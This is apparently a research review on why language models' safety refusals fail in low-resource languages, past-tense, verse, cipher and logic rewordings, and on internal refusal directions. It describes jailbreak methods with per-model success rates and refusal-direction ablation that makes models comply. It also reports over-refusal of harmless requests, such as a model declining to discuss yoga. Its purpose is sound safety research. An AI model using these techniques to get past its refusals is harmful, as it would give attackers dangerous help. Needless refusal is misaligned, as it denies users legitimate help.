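The proof compares the model with the best joint rule, h*. The model's error in Yoruba is at most h*'s error in Yoruba plus the rate at which the two disagree there. By the definition of distance, their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher in Yoruba than in English. Their disagreement rate in English is at most the model's English error plus h*'s English error. Adding these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors in the two languages.

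The bound limits the error in Yoruba but doesn't predict it. With an English error of 1%, half the distance at 38% and λ at 2%, the Yoruba error could be anywhere from zero to 41%. The bound also becomes useless if the set of possible rules is too flexible. English and Yoruba are easy to tell apart, so a flexible enough model could learn one rule for English and any rule at all for Yoruba. Some pairs of rules would then agree on every English request and disagree on every Yoruba one, which makes half the distance 100%. The bound is informative only if the model's refusals depend on an internal representation of meaning in which a Yoruba request lies close to its English original. Only evidence from inside models can establish whether this is so.

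### New wording or a new standard of harm

Moving from English to Yoruba can cause two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right response to any given input stays the same. For example, a request for help with card fraud is as harmful in Yoruba as in English. In concept shift, the right response changes because what counts as harmful depends on the culture or the law. In the lecture slides *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) splits a bound related to the one above into a term for each kind of shift, and calls concept shift "posterior drift".

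The Frontier Model Forum draws much the same line between "multilingual" and "multicultural" weaknesses. In one of its examples, an answer about biological materials poses little risk where the law restricts access to them, but may be of real help to an attacker in a country without such controls. Slurs are another example. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025) mentions that in South-East Asia "banana" can disparage people of Asian descent who have supposedly abandoned their own culture for a Western one.

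A cross-lingual jailbreak keeps the meaning of the request, so in principle it involves only covariate shift, which better generalization from English could fix. Concept shift would remain, because a model that applied English-language standards perfectly everywhere would still misjudge the slur.

A translation can bring in some of both. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers examine 30 prompts that were perfectly translated into Chinese, Thai or Bengali but had unusually large gaps in safety. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as references to the FBI or to US-specific racial slurs. In five of the 12, the words kept their meaning but the request came across differently, for example as less threatening or more formal. The sample is small and consists of extreme cases, so it can't show how common this is.

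Some cultural failures are also covariate shift rather than concept shift. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares generic translated requests with versions that refer to local groups, institutions or events. With the wording held fixed, the generic and local versions got past refusals about equally often, but of the requests that succeeded in at least one version, fewer than half succeeded in both. If a model refuses to help a well-known extremist group but helps an obscure local one, that is covariate shift, because the name is unfamiliar but the standard of harm has not changed.

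*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift guarantees very little about accuracy on the test data, even though the developer already knows the right answers. In one construction, the training examples sit at the odd-numbered points on a line and all belong to one class, while the test examples sit at the even-numbered points and all belong to the other. No point changes its class, so covariate shift holds, and the two sets are almost identical by the paper's distance measure. Yet a simple cut-off rule that fits the training examples gets nearly every test example wrong.

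Similarly, hardly any sentence is both English and Yoruba, so covariate shift, the assumption that the same sentence always deserves the same response, places almost no constraint on the Yoruba ones. The useful assumption is that the same *meaning* deserves the same response, and the model has to be able to recognize the meaning. The theorems show that for any training method without labelled examples from the target, neither covariate shift plus a small distance nor covariate shift plus a low λ guarantees success. These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that English refusals will fail in Yoruba, only that a developer cannot be sure they will work without checking some Yoruba examples.

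### Is safety data really concentrated in English?

The explanation holds only if safety training covered English much better than other languages. The most systematic evidence is a review of research by Yong, Ermis and colleagues. They reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language technology. They searched abstracts for "safe" or "safety" and discarded the 28% that were about something else. Papers on English outnumbered papers on Chinese, the next most studied language, about ten to one. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied.

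The reviewers also report that the gap is widening, and in absolute numbers it grew from five papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, when they counted 118 English-only papers and 35 that covered another language. But the field also grew much larger, and the share of papers that covered another language held steady, at 24% in 2023 and 23% in 2024.

Publications are a poor proxy for training data, however, because a company can buy refusal examples in Thai without publishing anything about them. The review also looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports mentioned multilingual safety training and testing. This evidence is more direct, but it still covers only what developers disclosed. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members train many of these models, wrote in July 2026 that safety training rarely takes place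 outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. Its members should know, but it gives no figures. It also notes that when a product is less safe outside English, the cause may be the filters around the model rather than the model itself.

English very probably dominates safety data. But the explanation is harder to test for commercial models, because nobody outside the companies knows how many refusal examples were in Swahili or Korean.

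### Four predictions

If mismatched generalization is the main cause of cross-lingual jailbreaks, four things should follow.

The distribution-shift explanation predicts that attacks will succeed most in languages that the model reads well but safety training missed, and less in languages that it barely reads, because a model cannot give useful help with a request it does not understand. GPT-3.5's trouble with Base64 fits this prediction. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also supports it. The paper measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately and found that, in low-resource languages, models often answered harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a general breakdown in following instructions does not explain the failure. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal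 Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which models apparently could not read the requests. Harmful requests written into images worked far better in English than in other scripts, even though models rarely refused requests in the other scripts. The paper calls this "robustness-by-failure".

If the explanation is right, failures should also depend on how well safety data covers a language, not just on how much text the language has. The two are hard to separate because languages with little text on the web usually have little safety data too. Zhang and colleagues found an extra, prompt-specific difficulty in 44% of Javanese prompts and 34% of Swahili prompts, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. This roughly fits, although Bengali is also low-resource and falls in the lower group. Across ten repeated runs, models were also less consistent in low-resource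 languages, more often refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another, so safety training seems to have had some effect in those languages, but a weaker one.

Atil and colleagues tested six models in ten languages and found that high-resource languages were safer when the request was plain but more vulnerable when it came with an elaborate jailbreak. Safety tuning covers high-resource languages better, which explains the first finding. The second may come from competing objectives, because an elaborate jailbreak works only if the model can follow its instructions, and models follow complicated instructions best in the languages they know best. If so, models become more vulnerable to plain requests and less vulnerable to elaborate jailbreaks as a language becomes rarer, and a study that mixes the two kinds of attack could find almost any pattern.

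The third prediction is that the same models should fail on other unfamiliar inputs. This prediction best separates the generalization view from the separate-threat view, because a fault specific to languages would give no reason to expect trouble with Base64. Unfamiliarity alone is not enough to cause failure, though. Wei and colleagues found that replacing letters with similar-looking numbers got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 9% of prompts and from Claude v1.3 on none. Researchers have since tried ciphers, verse and changes of tense on newer models.

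Finally, the gap should shrink as coverage grows. It did for role-play attacks on Claude v1.3, and it does for languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, training on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages cut the multilingual attack success rate of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, from 21.5% to 4.3%. But refusals of matched harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, because human raters judged only 65% of these prompts harmless. Still, the prediction has to be about how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Both views predict that Yoruba examples will help in Yoruba, but they differ on whether examples in other languages will help there too.

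### Models that are weakest in English

Zhang and colleagues found many configurations in which a model refuses least reliably in English, which none of the four predictions would lead one to expect. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports a similar case among open models. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of English requests and 5.3% of translated ones, while Olmo-3.1-32B moved in the opposite direction, from zero to 13.7%. The translated prompts also contained some new details, so the comparison between languages isn't exact, but both models received the same prompts.

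The bound is consistent with this, but that is weak support for it, because it only puts a ceiling on the Yoruba error and allows any value below it. Mismatched generalization is also consistent with this, since it explains one kind of failure, not all of them. A model may fail in English because of competing objectives, and its permissiveness may then fail to carry over to another language, as perhaps happened in Grok. Whether a language is safer or less safe than English would depend on whether compliance or refusal generalizes worse.

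The prompts might be responsible too. The MultiJail prompts were originally in English and may work best in that language. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared on XSafety, which used machine translation rather than the human translation used for MultiJail. But either kind of translation could weaken a prompt, so the XSafety result doesn't rule out this explanation by itself. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared US English prompts with human translations into Mexican Spanish and found that attacks through wording were weaker in Spanish, while attacks through images were stronger. The direction of the gap can therefore depend on the kind of attack as well as on the model.

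The distribution-shift explanation is hard to disprove if it allows English to be either the safest language or the least safe. When a model gives a harmful answer in Swahili, a supporter can say it didn't learn to refuse in that language, and when it doesn't give one, that it didn't learn to be helpful in it.

### Is the explanation circular?

This flexibility strengthens the earlier worry that "out of distribution" is only a name for whatever makes a model fail. The worry applies somewhat to Wei and colleagues, who reasonably judged that Base64 lies far from the safety data but had no way to measure how far.

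The distribution-shift explanation needs a measure of distance between the safety data and the attack's requests that doesn't depend on whether the attack worked. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David and colleagues describe how to estimate one. A classifier is trained to tell which of two sources an unlabelled example came from, such as the safety data or a set of Yoruba requests. This doesn't require sending any harmful requests to the model under test. The distance is twice the result of subtracting the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two sets from one. If the classifier does no better than chance, its error rates add up to one and the distance is zero. If it gets a quarter of each set wrong, the distance is one, and if it makes no errors, the distance is two, the maximum.

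This would be useless on raw text, because any competent classifier can separate English from Yoruba or Base64, and every distance would come out near two. It would have to use the model's internal representations or some other measure of meaning. Unless that choice is fixed in advance, the researcher could pick whichever representation best supports the theory.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a related measure, used to filter prompts. The filter converts each incoming prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of a fixed set of English jailbreak prompts. The similarity score is available before the protected model answers, so in that sense it is independent. But it measures how close a prompt is to known attacks, using a different model's embeddings. A Yoruba request could score as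 very similar to an English one and still be far from anything in the protected model's safety training.

An open model with published safety data would allow a better test. Researchers could measure how far several languages and ciphers are from that data, then predict the order of attack success before running the attacks. They would also need to measure comprehension separately, using harmless questions of similar difficulty. Otherwise, a supporter of the explanation could attribute every wrong prediction to the model's failure to understand. Suppose the model understands Yoruba and a cipher equally well, and Yoruba is closer to the safety data. If harmful requests still succeed more often in Yoruba, and the result holds for other pairs, then distance from the safety data is not what makes refusals fail.

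## Do other unusual rewordings fail in the same way?

If refusals fail in Yoruba because safety training rarely covered Yoruba, they should also fail on kinds of English that it rarely covered. They do, sometimes far more often than on translated requests. But the rewordings that look strangest to a human reader don't bypass refusals most often, which is hard to explain if unfamiliarity causes the failures.

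### Ciphers and encodings

Limited later evidence suggests that ciphers and encodings are no longer among the strongest attacks, as Base64 was in 2023. *Safety Is Not Universal* tested 14 models, 12 of them open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on requests for hate speech disguised in one of four ways. In English, the models resisted about 39% of the prompts that changed the form of the request, for instance by using a low-resource language, a data format or numbers in place of letters. They resisted about 30% of role-play prompts and 23% of prompts that led the model towards the harmful content one step at a time. They resisted only 7% of prompts that presented the hateful claim as a premise for logical analysis, even though these prompts are the closest to ordinary prose.

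Some of the extra resistance to altered forms may come from models not understanding the prompts, since the study counted every harmless reply as a successful defence. Developers may also have trained newer models on the best-known encodings. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, put the attack success rate of encodings used alone at 5–15%, slightly below role-play at 10–20%, but they give no source for either range. If training did lower the rate, that fits the prediction that the gap shrinks as coverage grows.

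### The past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a minimal rewording by having GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each of 100 harmful requests into a question about how people did the same thing in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted an attack as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer.

GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the reworded ones. A single attempt was enough for 57% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 53%, and the rate for Llama-3 8B, the most resistant of the eight models in the main test, rose from 0% to 27%. These figures depend on the judge, and GPT-4o's rate was 65% instead of 88% under a second one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

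Past-tense English is common in any large body of text, so these models certainly understood the questions. The only training data that the past tense might be far from is the safety data.

Perhaps the safety data contained few refusals of past-tense requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense questions paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on requests it had not seen. When the refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, while the refusal rate for harmless but sensitive requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack success rate fell to zero, but the refusal rate for harmless but sensitive requests rose to 22%. A small amount of data was therefore enough to close the gap, but this doesn't prove that missing data caused it, because new refusals could also overcome something the model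 had already learned.

The model might, for example, have learned that questions about the past are safe. Most questions about history are innocent, and a developer would want a helpful model to answer them. In that case, the training data covers past-tense questions well, but the model has generalized wrongly from them.

Changing the tense also changes the request a little. Asking how people once committed a fraud is not quite the same as asking for help with one, and a historian may deserve an answer. A faithful translation into Yoruba doesn't change what is being asked, so it adds no such reason to answer. If only the grammar mattered, the future tense should work about as well as the past, but it was less effective on every model tested, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful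 requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models treat historical questions as more benign.

Results from OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer, support the second suggestion. The past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, though these rates overstate the harm because the answers were often too general to be much use to an attacker. In successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning acknowledged that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about history. When the model recognises the danger and excuses it, unfamiliar input is not the cause of the failure.

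A better description is that the safety examples fit more than one rule. A model could learn to refuse requests for harmful instructions, or it could learn to refuse harmful information however someone asks for it. The two rules agree on nearly every direct request but disagree on past-tense questions. The distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound measures this kind of disagreement, so past-tense questions can be far from the safety data in that sense even though most of the words are the same. Someone who holds the generalization view can accept this, but must then give up the idea that a developer can spot the dangerous inputs by how odd they look.

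Andriushchenko and Flammarion also point to evidence that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages, and contrast this with its failure to carry over to another tense. Atil and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4o on only 3% to 8% of plain requests in each of ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that probably doesn't account for the whole gap between 8% and 57%. A change of tense seems to have been a much more serious problem for GPT-4o than a change of language.

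### Verse and other styles

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 harmful requests as poems in English or Italian and sent them to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the replies were harmful. In a larger and better controlled test, they had a model rewrite 1,200 English prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, as verse. Three models judged the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample. All three were also among the 25 models tested, and one had written the verse. The rate of harmful replies rose from 8.1% for the original prose to 43.1% for the verse.

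The effect varied widely between developers. The rate of harmful replies rose from 9.9% in prose to 72.0% in verse for DeepSeek's models, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful replies slightly less often in verse than in prose. "Universal" is therefore too strong a word for the attack. These results suggest that refusals can generalize to an unusual style, although only the developers know whether their models had seen verse in safety training.

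Bisconti and colleagues observe that smaller models often resisted better than larger ones from the same developer, and suggest that the smaller models may be unable to decode the metaphors. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern, with the full model giving harmful replies to 6.1% of the poems, the mini version to 3.7% and nano to 1.5%. But comprehension can't fully explain the results, because OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, gave harmful replies to 23.3% of the poems, compared with 8.9% for gpt-oss-120b.

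Metaphors in verse can also hide what a request is about, so the model has to work out the meaning before it can recognize the harm. The study doesn't test metaphor separately from metre or narrative, so its results can't show whether models fail because the form is unfamiliar or because the harmful words are missing.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 AI systems on prompts rewritten in five ways, including as bureaucratic prose, theological debate and stream of consciousness. Harmful replies rose from 3.8% for the original prompts to between 36.8% and 64.7%, depending on the rewriting. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that researchers in Italy had used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems. That figure matches this benchmark, which included no verse, while the earlier verse study, from much the same team, tested 25 systems.

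Newer models still have this problem. Across the five rewritings, Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful replies 15.6% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.2%. But each rewriting also gave the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting or translating the text, which the researchers chose to set helpfulness against safety. The benchmark thus combines mismatched generalization with competing objectives, and these figures don't show how much the style alone contributed. The judges were also told to count uncertain cases as unsafe, which will have raised the rates somewhat.

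### Combining techniques that fail alone

Shida and colleagues set out to test mismatched generalization directly. They proposed that safety training may teach a model to resist each known technique alone but not several at once. They wrote 70 harmful prompts in seven categories for gpt-oss-20b and tried combinations of three familiar techniques: an educational format, an expert role and an extra task alongside the request. They report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% for individual techniques to 71.4% for all three together.

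Those percentages make the experiment look stronger than it is. In the comparison of techniques, they are shares of seven harm categories, and the attack succeeded in one category, then in five. Only one of the three techniques was tested on its own, so the claim that each one fails alone is mostly untested. Adding the expert role to the other two didn't increase the number of categories, which was already five.

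The explanation is also open to question. Shida and colleagues argue that the combined prompt overloads the model's reasoning, leaving too little capacity for the safety check. Overload is a different cause from unfamiliarity, and a fair test would have to separate the two, perhaps by comparing the combined prompt with an equally demanding one whose parts the model has often seen together. The result is a reasonable warning against testing techniques one at a time, but so far it does little to confirm mismatched generalization.

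### Does language add to other attacks?

If a change of language and a jailbreak technique each weakened refusals independently, combining them should usually work better than either alone. Atil and colleagues tested this with two techniques. One rewrites the request as an expression in formal logic, and the other adds instructions and an optimized string that discourage refusal. The table shows the share of 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, that received harmful answers. In each cell, the first figure is the average of their results for English, Spanish, German and Chinese, and the second is the average for Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

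| Model | Plain request | Formal logic | Anti-refusal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% / 6% | 56% / 60% | 21% / 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% / 3% | 8% / 15% | 23% / 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% / 36% | 70% / 27% | 95% / 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% / 30% | 54% / 39% | 97% / 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% / 50% | 65% / 38% | 93% / 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% / 40% | 60% / 43% | 43% / 85% |

In general, models were safer in high-resource languages when given plain requests, but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. This pattern comes mainly from the open models, and neither part of it is clear in GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. With the anti-refusal prompt, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B were much more vulnerable in the low-resource languages.

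Combining a low-resource language with another attack can work less well than using the language alone. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting a request in a low-resource language as formal logic produced fewer harmful answers than the plain request did. Most likely, the models could follow Bengali or Telugu and could follow formal logic, but couldn't handle the two combined. The study didn't count invalid replies as harmful, so a confused model would look safer.

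Claude Sonnet 4 shows the opposite effect in some languages. It gave harmful answers to at most 6% of plain requests in any language. With the anti-refusal prompt, the rate was 0% in English but 44% in Turkish, 45% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. Atil and colleagues think the model detects the jailbreak in English. If so, it may have learned to resist this kind of jailbreak mostly in English, and the resistance did not carry over to these languages. Chinese is a high-resource language, so the amount of available text doesn't explain the pattern.

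The effect of defences also varied by language. Prompting models to check their own answers cut GPT-4o's harmful answers to the logic attack by 94% in German but only 67% in English. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same defence cut harmful answers to plain requests by 82% in Swahili but more than doubled them in English, from 11.5% to about 27.5%. A developer who tested it only in English would have rejected a defence that worked in Swahili.

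*Same Model, Different Weakness* compared jailbreaks in US English and Mexican Spanish, using 363 scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Each scenario had a text version and a version with an image, and nine native speakers of each language rated the replies. Attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time in English and 22.6% in Spanish. The drop was largest for role-play attacks, whose odds of success in Spanish were less than half those in English.

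Only one kind of visual attack grew stronger in Spanish, a harmful image with a harmless or ambiguous caption, for which the odds of success rose by about 58%. The success rate for image attacks as a whole fell from 26.7% in English to 22.6% in Spanish. Pixtral Large's rate fell from 50.5% to 32.0%, Claude's stayed at about 11%, and Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2% to 35.6%. Pixtral was the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen was the most vulnerable in Spanish.

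The researchers conclude that text and image attacks exploit separate weaknesses, and that safety training has tuned models to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks. The second conclusion doesn't fit the result, because a model that had learned to recognize role-play attacks only in English should be easier to fool with them in Spanish, but these attacks worked less well in Spanish. A simpler explanation is that role-play depends on persuasive wording, which can lose force in translation. The researchers reject this because they expect a poor cultural fit to weaken every attack equally. But an image needs no translation, so there is no reason to expect image attacks to weaken as much.

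### Are the same models weak to every shift?

Testing the third prediction requires giving the same requests to a large group of models in translation, in verse, in the past tense and in a cipher. None of these studies does that, so the best available evidence comes from models that appear in more than one test.

The verse study and the later benchmark share five models and draw on the same source of harmful prompts. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful reply.

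| Model | Verse | Five other rewritings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 61.5% |

The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns, so models that are weak to one literary style may well be weak to others. But five models is a very small sample, and differences in how much developers invest in safety overall could produce the same order. Testing only one style can also be misleading, since the Haiku model looks almost immune to verse but gives harmful replies to a quarter of the other rewritings.

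Models' vulnerability to a change of language doesn't follow the same order. gpt-oss-20b gave almost no harmful answers in Shukla and colleagues' test in Indian languages, and *How I Aligned Your Model* found the model's multilingual attack success rate close to zero. Yet it fails on nearly a quarter of the poems and more than half of the other rewritings. Llama-3-8B seems more vulnerable to a change of language than to the past tense, with an attack success rate of 45% in Kannada and Gujarati and 27% after 20 past-tense attempts, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran the past-tense test with a system prompt that encourages refusals. The studies used different prompts and judges, so these contrasts are suggestive at best.

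Atil and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they tested the same requests in each language and in formal logic. All four open models became much less safe when requests were in a low-resource language, and also when they were in English but in logical form. Claude Sonnet 4 held up against both. GPT-4o was nearly as safe in Swahili as in English, but gave harmful answers to 61% of the English requests in logical form. In this small group, every model that was vulnerable to low-resource languages was also vulnerable to logical form, but the reverse was not true. In the logic attack, the model is also told that it is working on formal semantics, so competing objectives may explain some of the attack's success.

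This pattern is compatible with the generalization view. Even if thin coverage caused both failures, a developer who trained on refusals in 20 languages and none in formal logic would produce a model like GPT-4o. A better experiment would train a model against one shift and then test it on the others, including harmless requests in every form to detect blanket refusal.

*Safety Is Not Universal* reports a small version of this experiment on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The researchers trained it to prefer refusing jailbreak prompts, but left out every prompt that used their most successful disguise, the logical analysis of a hateful premise. The model's defence rate against that disguise still rose from 6% to 39%. In another run they left out prompts about Native Americans, and the defence rate for those prompts rose from 32% to 73%. Training against some shifts helped against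 others, as the generalization view predicts, though it helped less with a new attack method than with a new target group. But the researchers included no harmless prompts, so some of the gain may come from the model refusing more often in general.

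## What fails inside the model when the language changes?

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can try to tell which happened by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They need the model's files to do this, so the evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones released in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can repeat these experiments on GPT or Claude.

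### The refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direction in this space that controls whether a model refuses.

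They gave 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to each of 13 open chat models, then averaged the activations for each group at a given layer and token. The difference is a candidate refusal direction:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

They calculated r at every layer for each formatting token between the user's request and the model's reply, then kept the version that controlled refusals best while changing other behaviour least.

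To remove the direction, the researchers subtract from each activation x the part that lies along r:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length one. In an invented example where each activation has only two numbers, harmful prompts average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2). Then r is (4, 0), and removing the component along r turns an activation of (4, 3) into (0, 3). Adding r to the harmless average gives the harmful average, (5, 2).

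Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, which shows that refusals depend on it. Adding the direction was enough to make them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

A single refusal direction is a good way to control refusals, but an incomplete description of how a model produces them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities, and found a different direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the rest, and adding any of the directions had much the same effect on behaviour.

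### One direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a direction found in one language controls refusals in another. They translated the prompts from Arditi and colleagues' study into 13 more languages with Google Translate. They first measured how often three models complied with 572 harmful prompts in each language, without any intervention. The table shows the results for seven of the 14 languages.

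| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Removing the English refusal direction made every tested model comply more often in every language. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, bringing compliance close to or above 90% in nearly all the languages. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

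Removing a refusal direction found in Thai also stops a model refusing in German, and the directions found in different languages are roughly parallel. This is strong evidence that refusals in these languages share a mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the mechanism so rarely activates in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measure this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. That ordering doesn't fit the explanation well, because Llama refused almost everything in German and very little in Yoruba. The researchers reply that harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score isn't a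 good measure of the separation that matters for refusal.

Their other evidence is more convincing. Harmful prompts that got past refusals lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. The researchers took the average difference between the prompts that got through and those the model refused. Adding this difference to refused prompts let 20% to 70% of them through, and subtracting it from prompts that had got through made the model refuse nearly all of them. A prompt's position between the two groups therefore seems to affect whether the model refuses it.

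### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful prompts before any intervention and after removal of a refusal direction found in each language.

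| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The raw figures are misleading for Bashkir and Tajik, where compliance had little room to rise. Ivanova therefore divides the change in compliance by the largest increase possible:

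Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction eliminated about four-fifths of the model's remaining refusals on Bashkir prompts (Δ = (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) ≈ 0.81). Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse the same prompts more often (Δ = −1.30).

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusals do not reliably control refusals in any language. This fits the Bashkir results but is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% on Belarusian prompts and from 4.9% to 33.2% on English prompts.

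A weak Bashkir direction doesn't imply a separate Bashkir refusal mechanism, because the method needs refusals to find what causes them. When a model answers nearly nine in ten harmful prompts, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts probably reflects their topics more than refusal. Most of the few refusals that remained in Bashkir and Tajik depended on the English direction, since removing it eliminated them.

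Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse many requests in all three languages when this direction is added. Its silhouette scores followed compliance more closely than in the earlier study, falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir.

These results come from one model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova, who is fluent in Russian and knows some Turkish and Farsi, checked the translations, but this check is weaker for Bashkir than for the other two languages. Some of the very high compliance in Bashkir may be due to prompts that lost their harmful meaning in translation.

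### Detecting harm and refusing are separate

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Because models usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the others, the direction could represent harm, refusal or some of both. To tell these apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful requests that three small models had answered and harmless ones that the models had refused.

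They found that activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. At the last formatting token before the reply, activations grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Removing the formatting tokens reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse them, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions were different. The researchers therefore asked the model whether each request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which a model might also say to refuse.

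Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". So the harmfulness direction changed how the model classified the request, and the refusal direction mostly changed how it replied. This is good evidence that a model can have a harmfulness representation (a signal that separates harmful from harmless requests) without using it to refuse.

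Zhao and colleagues also measured both signals during English jailbreaks. Optimized strings and elaborate templates generally reduced the refusal signal, sometimes while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes made the model represent the request as harmless. English attacks can therefore reduce the harmfulness signal or only the refusal signal, and both are also possible when the language changes.

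### A harm signal can be present but too weak

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a weak signal can prevent a refusal. Suppose a language model gives every request a harm score and refuses whenever the score is above 2. Within each language, the scores of harmful requests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Language | Mean score of harmful requests | Share refused |
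|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 98% |
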